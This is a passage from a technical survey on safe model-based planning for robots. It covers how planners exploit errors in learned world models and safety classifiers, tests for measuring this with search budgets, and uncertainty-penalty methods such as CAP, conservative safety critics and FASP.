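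Over 14 steps, the predicted cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 training runs. In the other run, the real cost was close to zero. The shortfall was 33% of the real cost in the eight-against-eight battle with a budget of zero, and 35% in a task with a simulated running robot. In the battle, the error in scoring states was less than 1% of the real cost, so perfect cost labels would have reduced the shortfall very little. These are estimates from stored episodes, because the exact terms are hard to measure.

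Errors in the dynamics matter more than errors in the cost, partly because one wrong state affects every later step. In the paper's worst-case bound for 14 steps, with γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.01 adds 0.13 to the possible gap if it is in the cost and 0.83 if it is in the next-state probabilities.

In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of error separately. Their planner, TierCEM, is a version of the cross-entropy method that checks constraints in order of priority. If no candidate satisfies a constraint, TierCEM keeps the candidates that violate it least. In the test, a point had to reach a goal without entering a circular obstacle or leaving a square workspace. They ran six scenarios with five random seeds each. A negative margin in the table means a violation.

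| What the planner used | Closest distance to goal | Lowest obstacle margin | Lowest boundary margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | +0.64 | Reached the goal through the obstacle |
| Exact margins and dynamics | 0.23 | +0.67 | +0.85 | Reached the goal safely |
| Learned margins | 0.23 | +0.68 | +0.80 | Reached the goal safely |
| Margins learned only from the area left of the obstacle | 3.31 | +0.61 | +0.71 | Stopped short |
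| Exact margins with random noise added | 3.94 | +1.00 | +1.25 | Stopped short |
| Exact margins, dynamics with an 80% speed error | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 | Reached the goal, with violations in 3 of 5 runs |

Poor margins made the planner too cautious. Among the scenarios with constraints, only wrong dynamics led to violations. This is evidence that an accurate classifier is not enough to make a planner safe, since the margins in the last row were exact. It is much weaker evidence that classifier errors are harmless.

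The noisy margins probably caused caution because the planner judges a plan by its worst step, and random noise tends to make the worst step look worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 and is independent at each step, the lowest of eight errors averages about −0.5. A plan that stays 0.5 from the obstacle would therefore appear, on average, to touch it. The planner also has little to exploit when the noise is redrawn each round, because an error that favors a plan in one round may be gone in the next, whereas a classifier that always overlooks glass doors repeats its error every round.

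The classifier trained on the left side had to extrapolate to the goal area and part of the obstacle, and its predictions there happened to be cautious. This isn't guaranteed, since the cost model in the two-action example had no examples of the hazard and predicted no cost. The test also compares a large speed error with margin errors of a different kind, so it cannot show which would be worse at equal severity. It covers one simple task, with five runs per scenario.

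Accepting an unsafe plan because the predicted dynamics are wrong is still a false-safe error, so the experiment does not make such errors any less dangerous.

In practice, the world model and the safety margins are usually both learned, which makes their errors harder to separate. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also tested a simulated task in which a planner pushes a T-shaped block past a forbidden zone. Avoiding the zone had priority over staying in a lane. The planner entered the zone in 0.5% of time steps with exact states and margins, and in 10.4% with a learned world model and learned margins, although the classifier separated safe and unsafe latent states well. The learned version also searched fewer candidates, so the learned parts may not explain the whole increase.

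If step 2 points to the dynamics, the world model needs more recorded transitions of the kind the failed plan relied on. Sometimes the predictions are obviously wrong, as when the world model moved the simulated car out of a danger zone in one step, but a smaller speed error can look plausible.

### Information the latent state has lost

No classifier can recover information that is missing from its input. In what Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*, the observations don't show whether the system is unsafe now. For example, a colour camera barely registers the temperature of wax. In what they call a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming, as with rice in an opaque bottle.

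To detect an estimation gap, they measure how much the encoded observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. They train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output, calibrate its probabilities on separate data, and compute

[H(Y) − L] / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and L is the classifier's average log loss on held-out examples. A score of 0 means the classifier found no useful information, and a score of 1 means the observation determines the label. The score is a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more information from the observation.

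For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The difference in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, at 87% and 97%, because most examples are safe and a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 63% for colour and 98% for infrared.

Unexpectedly, most of the colour-only world model's errors were false alarms. When Kim and colleagues used it to predict 16 steps ahead on held-out data, 14.9% of its labels were false alarms and 1.8% were false-safe errors. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan off the hotplate would overheat the wax. False alarms can cause real failures when they make the action that would avoid the danger look unsafe. If lifting the pan looks as dangerous as leaving it there, the fallback policy won't favour lifting it, which may be why the colour-only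 filter so often left the pan on the heat.

Kim and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training a world model that receives only colour images to predict infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 hardware trials. However, the model's information score was still only 0.15, so the colour images provided no more information about the current temperature than before. The filter also intervened at lower and more variable temperatures than one with an infrared camera. From the extra training, the model apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but not how to tell how hot the wax was.

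The rice task shows that average accuracy can hide a difference between two models' predictions. On held-out data, the colour-only world model predicted the right label 98.2% of the time, and a model that also had a touch sensor was right 98.5% of the time. But where the two disagreed, the model with touch was right in about 75% of cases. An average over all moments includes many that are easy to label, so an engineer should test predictions made just before a failure.

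More data from the same camera would not close this gap, because full and empty bottles look the same until rice comes out. The training set already had 650 trajectories, half with an empty bottle. One option is to add a sensor, and another is to accept the uncertainty and calibrate the filter's threshold. With a target of accepting 12% of spilling actions, the calibrated colour-only filter let 7 of 50 full bottles spill, but it also refused most pours from an empty bottle. Mootz and colleagues note that how often a filter refuses safe actions depends on the latent representation.

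If the images contain the information needed to predict the safety label but the encoder discards it, the robot doesn't need a new sensor. A quick check is to train a separate network directly on the images. If that network predicts the label well and a classifier on the latent state doesn't, the encoder is discarding the information. Mootz and colleagues describe two designs that could help. One adds the safety labels to the world model's training loss, and the other trains a second encoder on the labels alone.

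### Noise in the label itself

Labelers' mistakes and poor sensor readings can also make labels wrong. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) studies errors in a *labelling function*, which reports whether an event such as "the light is red" has occurred. In a self-driving car, slush on the camera or a truck in front could cause a wrong report. The agent uses these reports to track its progress through a task, so one error can affect everything it does afterwards.

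In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Visiting the depot ends the task, and the robot can't always tell gold from a less valuable mineral. The paper analyses two common ways of handling this uncertainty.

One method is to treat an event as true if its estimated probability is at least 50%. Suppose the robot digs in a square that has a 60% chance of containing gold. It records that it has gold and goes to the depot, where it fails 40% of the time. Digging in three such squares would raise its chance of success to about 94% if the squares are independent. But the record leaves out the probability, so the policy has no reason to keep digging.

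The other method keeps the probability but treats each reading as new evidence. If a square has a 30% chance of containing gold, five digs there raise the robot's estimate to 83%, because 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. The true probability is still 30%, since either every dig in that square produces gold or none does.

Li and colleagues show that even the best possible labelling function can be unsafe when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose, for example, that a car must pass a traffic light but can see only forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. If the light is green 60% of the time, the most likely label for a crossing in reverse is "green", although 40% of those crossings run a red light. Training with this label would reward the car for reversing through the intersection instead of waiting. A more accurate classifier would not help, because green is the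 more likely colour. The planner needs to account for the 40% chance of a red light instead of treating the crossing as safe.

Li and colleagues propose estimating how far the task has progressed instead of labelling each event separately. They also consider a policy that learns directly from the full history without labels, but such policies are hard to train and need a lot of data.

The same problem can affect redundant safety checks. If two classifiers each miss 2% of hazards and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.04%. If glare makes them miss the same hazards, both will miss 2%. An engineer should therefore measure how often the two fail together before relying on the second check.

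## Testing whether a planner is exploiting its labels

An engineer can test whether a planner tends to select plans with label errors by giving it more and more search and counting how often its chosen plans are unsafe in reality. Tracing one failed plan to a label error can't show this, because the planner may have chosen that plan by chance. In the earlier 300-plan example, a larger search made the chosen plan far more likely to be unsafe, while the result of a random audit hardly changed. A real planner that exploits its labels should show the same pattern, though probably less clearly.

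### The search-budget test

1. Freeze the world model, the safety classifier, its threshold and the planner's code.
2. Pick starting situations that are not in the training data. Run the planner from each one at several budgets, for example 1, 30, 300 and 3,000 accepted candidates, and save the plan it chooses each time. A planner with only one accepted plan has nothing to choose between, so this budget gives the error rate without selection.
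3. Execute every saved plan from start to finish in a simulator, without replanning. If there is no simulator, run the plans on the robot with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, and ask people to label the recordings without telling them which budget produced which plan.
4. For each budget, calculate the share of executed plans that were unsafe. Calculate the same share for held-out plans that the classifier accepted.

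If the gap between chosen and held-out plans widens as the budget grows, the planner is exploiting errors. If the gap is the same at every budget, including a budget of one, the planner's candidates are probably riskier than the held-out plans to begin with.

Both rates must be shares of accepted plans. Engineers often report the share of unsafe plans that a classifier accepts, but this share can't be compared with either rate.

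Some violations have causes other than the learned labels. A planner that relaxes a constraint when it finds no acceptable plan may execute a plan that it predicts will violate the constraint, so those runs need to be counted separately. A planner may also execute an average of several good plans without checking the average. Repeating the test with the simulator's exact dynamics and safety labels exposes these faults, because any remaining violations cannot come from the learned parts.

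### How many runs the test needs

Suppose 300 independent runs at one budget produce no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no violations, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

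Runs in the same room are not independent, because a classifier that overlooks a glass door in one run will probably overlook it in the others. In the worst case, all the runs in a room succeed or fail together, so 300 runs spread over ten rooms provide only as much evidence as ten independent runs. If none of them has a violation, the test shows only that the violation rate is below 26%.

A trend can take fewer runs to detect, because every starting situation has a result at each budget. The engineer counts the situations in which more search turned a safe choice into an unsafe one, and those in which it did the opposite. If search made no difference, both changes would be equally likely. Six changes for the worse and none for the better would then be significant, because six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time.

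### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal exploitation

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, but the plans a planner chooses do not. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) point out that optimisation concentrates on model errors that are rare in the data. Suppose a classifier is wrong only in a region that contains 0.1% of the held-out examples. Those errors lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but if predicted reward is high in that region, the planner may end up there on every run.

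Held-out tests also tend to use latent states encoded from real images, whereas a planner relies on predicted ones. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* applied the same obstacle detector to both in a driving task. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.85 on states based on real observations and fell to 0.71 over 15 predicted steps. Guessing would give 0.5. Since the detector was the same, the loss came from the predictions. Disagreement among the planner's ensemble of models gave no useful warning, with an AUC of 0.52.

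Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a larger drop on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner ranks plans by *goal distance*, the distance in latent space between the predicted final state and an image of the goal. Goal distance separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUC of 0.94 when the researchers calculated it from the real final image, but only 0.54 when they used the predicted state. Part of the drop may come from selection, because the planner had already chosen many of these plans for their low predicted distance.

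An engineer should therefore test the classifier on predicted states as well as real ones. These tests measure how well it works on ordinary plans only, unless the predicted states come from plans the planner itself produced.

### A longer search that loses good plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a test much like this one in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, but measured whether plans reached a goal instead of whether they were safe. They executed the planner's current plan after every iteration of its search. They tested three released world models: DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which predict the features of a pretrained image encoder, and LeWM, which learns its own encoder. The planners were the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those that score better.

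The clearest case was Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. CEM with DINO-WM sampled 300 action sequences per iteration. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 iterations, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling, while the true distance reached its minimum at iteration 11 and then rose.

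Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single iterations to see how much of a predicted advantage was real. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted goal distance between two candidates also appeared in their true distances. By iteration 20, this dropped to 44%, so the planner was choosing between candidates mostly on the basis of model error.

The problem came from the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's validation loss looked normal.

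To compare planners, they took the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved and calculated the *adversarial rate*, which is the share of those problems that the final plan failed. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of the 13 combinations they tested, and at most 8% in the other six. The last two columns below give the final plan's success rate with and without a repair called the *round-trip check*.

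| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
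| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

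The adversarial rate can make exploitation look worse than it is, because it compares the final plan with the best plan from any iteration. If each plan had an independent 50% chance of success, nearly every problem would count as solved at some point, and the adversarial rate would be about 50% without any exploitation. The success rate at each iteration doesn't have this bias. It fell sharply on Wall, but for CEM on Cube it fell only from 68% to 64%. A safety test should likewise report the rate of unsafe plans at each budget.

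Lower prediction error didn't reliably mean less exploitation either. When Tian and colleagues recalculated the statistics LeWM uses to normalise its activations in TwoRoom, the model's validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

They also tried to distinguish plans that still succeeded from plans that had turned bad using only the model's prediction. On Wall and Cube, none of the scores they tried had an AUC above 0.63, including several that measure how unfamiliar a predicted state is. Nearly all the bad plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image. Limiting each action to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the rate stayed at 16% on Cube, where the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

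Replanning can hide failures of the first plan. In the standard Wall benchmark, the planner stops after ten iterations and can plan again from wherever the agent ends up. CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. Replanning can't undo a robot's collision with a person, so a safety test should also report what the first plan does.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

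The round-trip check uses a second small network, trained on real recordings, to estimate the action between two consecutive latent states. During planning, the network estimates the actions from the predicted states. If its estimates don't match the planned actions, those actions probably wouldn't produce the predicted states.

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, so the network can't recover each action. Moving right and then left can lead to the same place as moving left and then right. The check therefore compares only the sum of the actions in each block. For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is

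r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²

where sₜ is the planned sum for block t, zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after it, and g is the sum that the network reads back. Suppose a plan has one block that moves five units to the right, but the predicted states look like a move of three. Its mismatch is then (3 − 5)² = 4. The planner adds r, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted goal distance, so inconsistent plans rank lower.

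On Wall, the check reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues measured this. It raised the success rate in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and five of those gains were statistically significant. In the other six combinations, it brought no significant gain, and the success rate fell in five. A builder should therefore run the test before adding the check. The gain was also small on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques whose effects don't simply add up.

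The planner can still search for plans that pass the check. On Wall, doubling the search from 30 to 60 iterations lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%. That is still far better than the 28% without the check, but the drop suggests that the search was also finding errors in the check.

The check also misses errors that don't show up in the actions. For example, when a robot tilts an opaque bottle, the predicted images can match the tilt but leave out the rice that will spill. The check also can't detect when a classifier gives the wrong safety label to a correctly predicted state.

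### An early case and a small gap

Researchers had seen the same divergence in models that predict physical states instead of image features. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compared a plan's predicted reward with its true reward as the optimiser worked. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the true reward fell while the predicted reward stayed high. The effect was stronger with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, than with CEM. It didn't occur in Cartpole, a simpler balancing task for which the model was accurate after a few episodes.

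Boney and colleagues also trained a model of a chemical reactor and used it to plan how three valves should raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The real outcome differed greatly from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit of 300 kPa. The model predicted pressure directly, so the error was in the dynamics, not in a learned safety label.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found only a small average gap between predicted and actual returns, and suggest that their planner may not be exploiting its model. They measured the gap on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, using ten test episodes for each of three random seeds. The planner refined only five candidates, once each, over a horizon of 15 steps. This takes 75 evaluations of the world model per time step, compared with 120,000 for the PlaNet planner. Spieler and Behnke attribute the small gap to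 the short horizon and perhaps to replanning. Their result fits the view that a planner that searches very little has little chance to exploit errors, but they tested only one search budget, so it cannot show whether the gap would grow with more search.

### From task success to safety labels

Apart from the reactor example, these planning experiments measured only task success or return, not how often chosen plans were falsely labeled safe. A plan may miss its goal without causing harm, or hit something on the way to reaching it, so CEM's adversarial rate of 52% on Wall doesn't mean that half of its plans would be dangerous.

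The results still matter for safety because a safety classifier labels the same predicted states. If a planner searching for a low goal distance selects a false prediction, the safety labels for that prediction can be wrong too, even though the search never targeted them.

It is harder to infer how strongly a search would exploit the labels themselves. A lower predicted goal distance always improves a plan's score, so the planner keeps selecting for errors that reduce it. With a yes-or-no safety label, a plan only has to pass, and looking any safer doesn't improve its score. Selection for label errors is stronger if unsafe shortcuts earn more reward, or if the planner subtracts a graded penalty for danger. To measure it, a builder needs to run the search-budget test on the actual labels.

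### When the search or the objective is at fault

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues test for this by computing the model's predicted goal distance for a plan known to succeed. If that plan scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. If the planner tried a plan that scored at least as well but failed, the model's scoring is wrong.

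With DINO-WM, 29 of the 34 failures on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, were search failures, while all 67 failures on Metaworld were scoring failures. Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. This helped on PushT, where most failures had come from the search, and successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted goal distance on 108 of 112 tasks but did not increase successes, which went from 45 to 43.

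They also deliberately damaged the PushT model by storing its numbers at lower precision. Scoring failures made up 22% of the failures on a set of development tasks at full precision and 91% at 4 bits. A builder can damage a model in the same way to check that a test can detect exploitation.

This method needs a change for safety, because an unsafe shortcut may really earn more reward than a known safe plan. A planner that ranks the shortcut first hasn't necessarily scored it wrongly. The engineer should check whether the classifier accepted the shortcut and whether it also accepted the safe plan.

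The planning objective can also cause failures, even with a good model. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) studied planners that score the predicted state at the end of a plan but execute only the first part before planning again. Such a planner may choose a route that moves away from the goal for five steps and returns in the next five. If it replans after step five, it may never execute the return. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed the problem on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task, so the earlier failures had made the model look worse than it was.

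Changing when the planner scores a plan wasn't always enough. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best planner that relied on a single score succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a system that moved between waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang again measured task success, not safety.

An objective that lets a robot keep postponing a safe action can also cause crashes that look like the result of false-safe labels. Suppose a robot plans to speed up for five steps and then brake before a wall. The classifier correctly labels the whole plan safe, but the robot replans after five steps and chooses to speed up again. It may eventually be too close to stop, even though each plan was labeled correctly. Executing each plan to the end, as in step 3 of the test, avoids this confusion. If the robot will replan in use, the engineer should also test it with the same replanning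 interval, and repeat those runs with exact dynamics and labels to see whether the crashes remain.

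## Raising predicted cost where the model is uncertain

One defence against false-safe errors is to make a plan look more expensive when the model is unsure about it. The planner then accepts a plan only if

predicted cost + κ × uncertainty ≤ budget.

The weight κ sets how much uncertainty raises the predicted cost. This is a form of *pessimistic labelling*, which means calling a state or plan unsafe unless the evidence for its safety exceeds a margin. Here the margin grows with the uncertainty.

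Suppose the budget is 1 and the planner has two plans. Plan A has a reward of 10, a predicted cost of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Plan B has a reward of 14, a predicted cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 1.2.

| Weight κ | Penalised cost of A | Penalised cost of B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | A |
| 6 | 1.1 | 7.5 | Neither |

The planner rejects B once κ exceeds about 0.58 and rejects A once κ exceeds 5. The range between these values is wide because B is 12 times as uncertain as A. If the two plans were equally uncertain, no value of κ would make the planner reject B and accept A, because B has the lower predicted cost.

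The penalty can reduce the selection effect because plans that rank first due to a model error often pass through states where the model has little data. But this works only if the uncertainty is high wherever the model badly underestimates cost.

### Penalties on reward came first

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed log of experience, so the policy can't try a promising action to see whether it works. Many offline methods therefore train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of data.

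MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) ends an imagined rollout with a large penalty when it reaches a state and action on which the ensemble disagrees too much. COMBO (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains a value function to give lower values to states and actions from imagined rollouts and higher values to those in the log, without using an uncertainty estimate.

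Penalizing reward for uncertainty guards against overestimated returns, but it doesn't enforce a safety limit. With a weight of 1, subtracting the uncertainty from the reward would leave A with 9.9 and B with 12.8, so the planner would still choose B. Adding the uncertainty to the predicted cost with the same weight puts B over the safety limit, so the planner rejects it however high its reward.

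### A guarantee for penalised costs

Ma and colleagues applied MOPO's kind of analysis to cost. Their method is called Conservative and Adaptive Penalty, or CAP. Let u(s, a) be at least as large as the distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, and let β be an upper limit on the total cost from any state. For every policy,

real cost ≤ average over the model's rollouts of Σ γᵗ [c(sₜ, aₜ) + γβ u(sₜ, aₜ)].

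If the right-hand side is within the budget, the policy is *feasible*, meaning its real average cost is also within the budget. The proof adds up the effects of wrong predictions along a rollout. Each error in the next-state probabilities changes the expected remaining cost by at most β times the error's size, and the penalty is at least that large.

The planner can calculate the right-hand side inside the model, without trying the policy in reality. Because the inequality holds for all policies at once, it still holds for whichever policy the search selects. A bound that holds for each policy only with high probability could fail for the selected one.

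For environments with finite sets of states S and actions A, Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable u is

u(s, a) = √[ |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8 n(s, a)) ],

where n(s, a) is the number of times the data contain action a in state s. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the penalised budget is then feasible in reality. If training lasts K episodes, multiplying the term inside the logarithm by K extends the guarantee to every policy that the agent uses along the way.

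This penalty is usually far too large to use. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, u is about 8.9/√n, so it only falls to 0.1 after roughly 7,900 visits to the same state and action. If costs are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, then γβ is 99, and the penalty is still 9.9 after those visits, almost ten times the maximum cost of a step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty may leave no acceptable policy.

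### Adjusting the weight from real costs

CAP therefore uses κ/√n(s, a) as the penalty in small environments and adjusts κ after each real episode:

κ ← max{0, κ + α(real cost − budget)}

Here α is a step size. The planner becomes more cautious after an episode that goes over budget and less cautious after one that stays under it.

Suppose A's true cost is 0.5 and B's is 1.7, with κ starting at 0 and α = 0.5. The planner chooses B twice, which raises κ to 0.7, so it switches to A. Because A's cost is under budget, κ falls to 0.45, and the planner goes back to B. If the model never changed, the planner would choose B in 5 of every 12 episodes in the long run, for an average cost of exactly 1. The update therefore controls the average cost but not the cost of each episode.

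CAP also trains the model on each new episode, so the model should soon predict a higher cost for B, which would end this cycle. With a budget of zero, κ can never fall, because no real cost is below zero.

For larger tasks, CAP plans with a version of the cross-entropy method and estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of networks. When the model uses physical states, u is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. When it uses images, u is the disagreement between the networks' predictions of the next latent state. The predicted standard deviation is a weaker signal of model error than disagreement, because it includes randomness in the environment and a network can predict a small one and still be wrong.

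Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random 64-square grid worlds. CAP had no violations and earned nearly as much reward as a planner that knew the real dynamics. Fixed weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 kept the average cost within the limit from the second episode, but violations kept accumulating. This happened because a weight that suited one world was too low for another. CAP's weight was adjustable in this test, so the theorem didn't guarantee its result.

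They then compared CAP with two methods that learn without a model, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, on the running and racing tasks described earlier. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 152 | CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| Running, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
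| Running, 152 | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Racing from images, 0 | CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Racing from images, 0 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Racing from images, 0 | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

CAP broke the speed limit in fewer than 2% of its training episodes on the running task, but the car skidded in almost half of its training episodes on the racing task. FOCOPS did worse over the same number of episodes, with violations in 172 of its first 200, while PPO-Lagrangian never learned to drive well. CAP had fewer total violations partly because it needed less training. A fixed weight of 10 prevented learning on both tasks, and weights of 0 and 0.1 led to many violations.

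### Raising the cost of actions the policy prefers

A system can also be pessimistic without estimating uncertainty, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, showed for agents that learn by acting in the task itself. The agent has no world model and only finds out whether each state is a failure. It trains a *safety critic* Q(s, a), which estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure, by minimising

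α(E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½ E_data[(Q − target)²].

The squared term trains the critic to match a target that combines the observed failure signal with the critic's own estimate for the next state. The other term raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this term from conservative Q-learning, which COMBO later extended to imagined rollouts. They reversed its sign because a high value here means a high predicted risk of failure.

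Suppose the critic stores a separate number for each state and action. If the policy chooses an action with probability p and that action makes up a share q of the data in that state, each update shifts its estimate by α(p/q − 1). The estimate rises by 9α for an action that the policy chooses 50% of the time but that makes up 5% of the data. It falls by 0.9α for an action that the policy chooses 5% of the time but that makes up 50% of the data. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's actions, but it can underestimate the danger of an action that is common in the data and that the policy seldom picks.

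This matters because the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest Q, even if none meets the safety threshold. Choosing this way favours actions whose danger is underestimated, much like the biased cost values described earlier. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the allowed probability of failure and V is the recent failure rate. When V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no probability is low enough to meet it.

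Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d) γM/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and d limits how much the policy may change in one update. M is the largest average change in failure risk, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates such changes. With γ = 0.99 and d and M both 0.01, the last term is 14. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless Δ is about 0.14, or 14 times M. A separate result shows that the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps, if χ shrinks at the right rate.

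In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. A safety critic based on ensemble disagreement also brought failures close to zero, but took longer. Even with χ set to 0, the agents failed quite often early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate. Conservative losses did poorly on their own in a test described in the next section.

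### Generating unsafe and unfamiliar examples

A fixed log may contain few of the dangerous actions that a policy would discover. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate such actions and train the cost critics to rate them as expensive. Their method, FASP, works in four steps:

1. Score each recorded action by the worst discounted cost over the following steps. With a discount of 0.95 and a cost of 1 for a violation, a score above 0.5 means that a violation occurs within 14 steps, counting the current one.
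2. Train a generative network to produce states and actions for a given score and remaining cost. A classifier trained on the scores picks out the unsafe ones.
3. Give the same network scores and costs outside the range of the log. If it reconstructs the resulting state and action poorly, treat them as unfamiliar.
4. Train the cost critics so that their average estimate over the unsafe and unfamiliar examples is at least a set threshold. Train the reward critics so that their average estimate is at most another threshold.

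The lower reward estimates are a second line of defence, for cases where the cost critic still underrates a very rewarding action.

On nine simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, FASP had an average cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72. FISOR, a method with hard safety constraints, had an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.48. A transformer-based method had a slightly higher average reward than FASP, at 0.74, but its average cost of 1.11 was over the limit.

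The scoring threshold strongly affected both cost and reward. In a task where a simulated ant must obey a speed limit, a threshold based on one step of lookahead gave a cost of 2.66. With 14 steps, the cost fell to 0.07 and the reward was 0.83. With 24 steps, the cost was zero, but the reward fell to 0.41.

FASP's protection depends on whether the generated examples resemble the errors the policy would exploit. The training rule also constrains only the average estimated cost, so one dangerous action can keep a low estimate if others have high ones. Tao and colleagues prove that a large enough weight on the constraint raises the estimate for every example above the threshold. But the weight needed depends on the true costs, which the algorithm has no access to.

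### Taking the worst of four critics

If several cost critics disagree, a system can simply use the highest estimate. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this with four critics. Their agent adapts to a new task by using its history of actions and outcomes as input, while all its network weights stay fixed. For each candidate action, the shield calculates

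margin = remaining budget − highest of the four predicted future costs.

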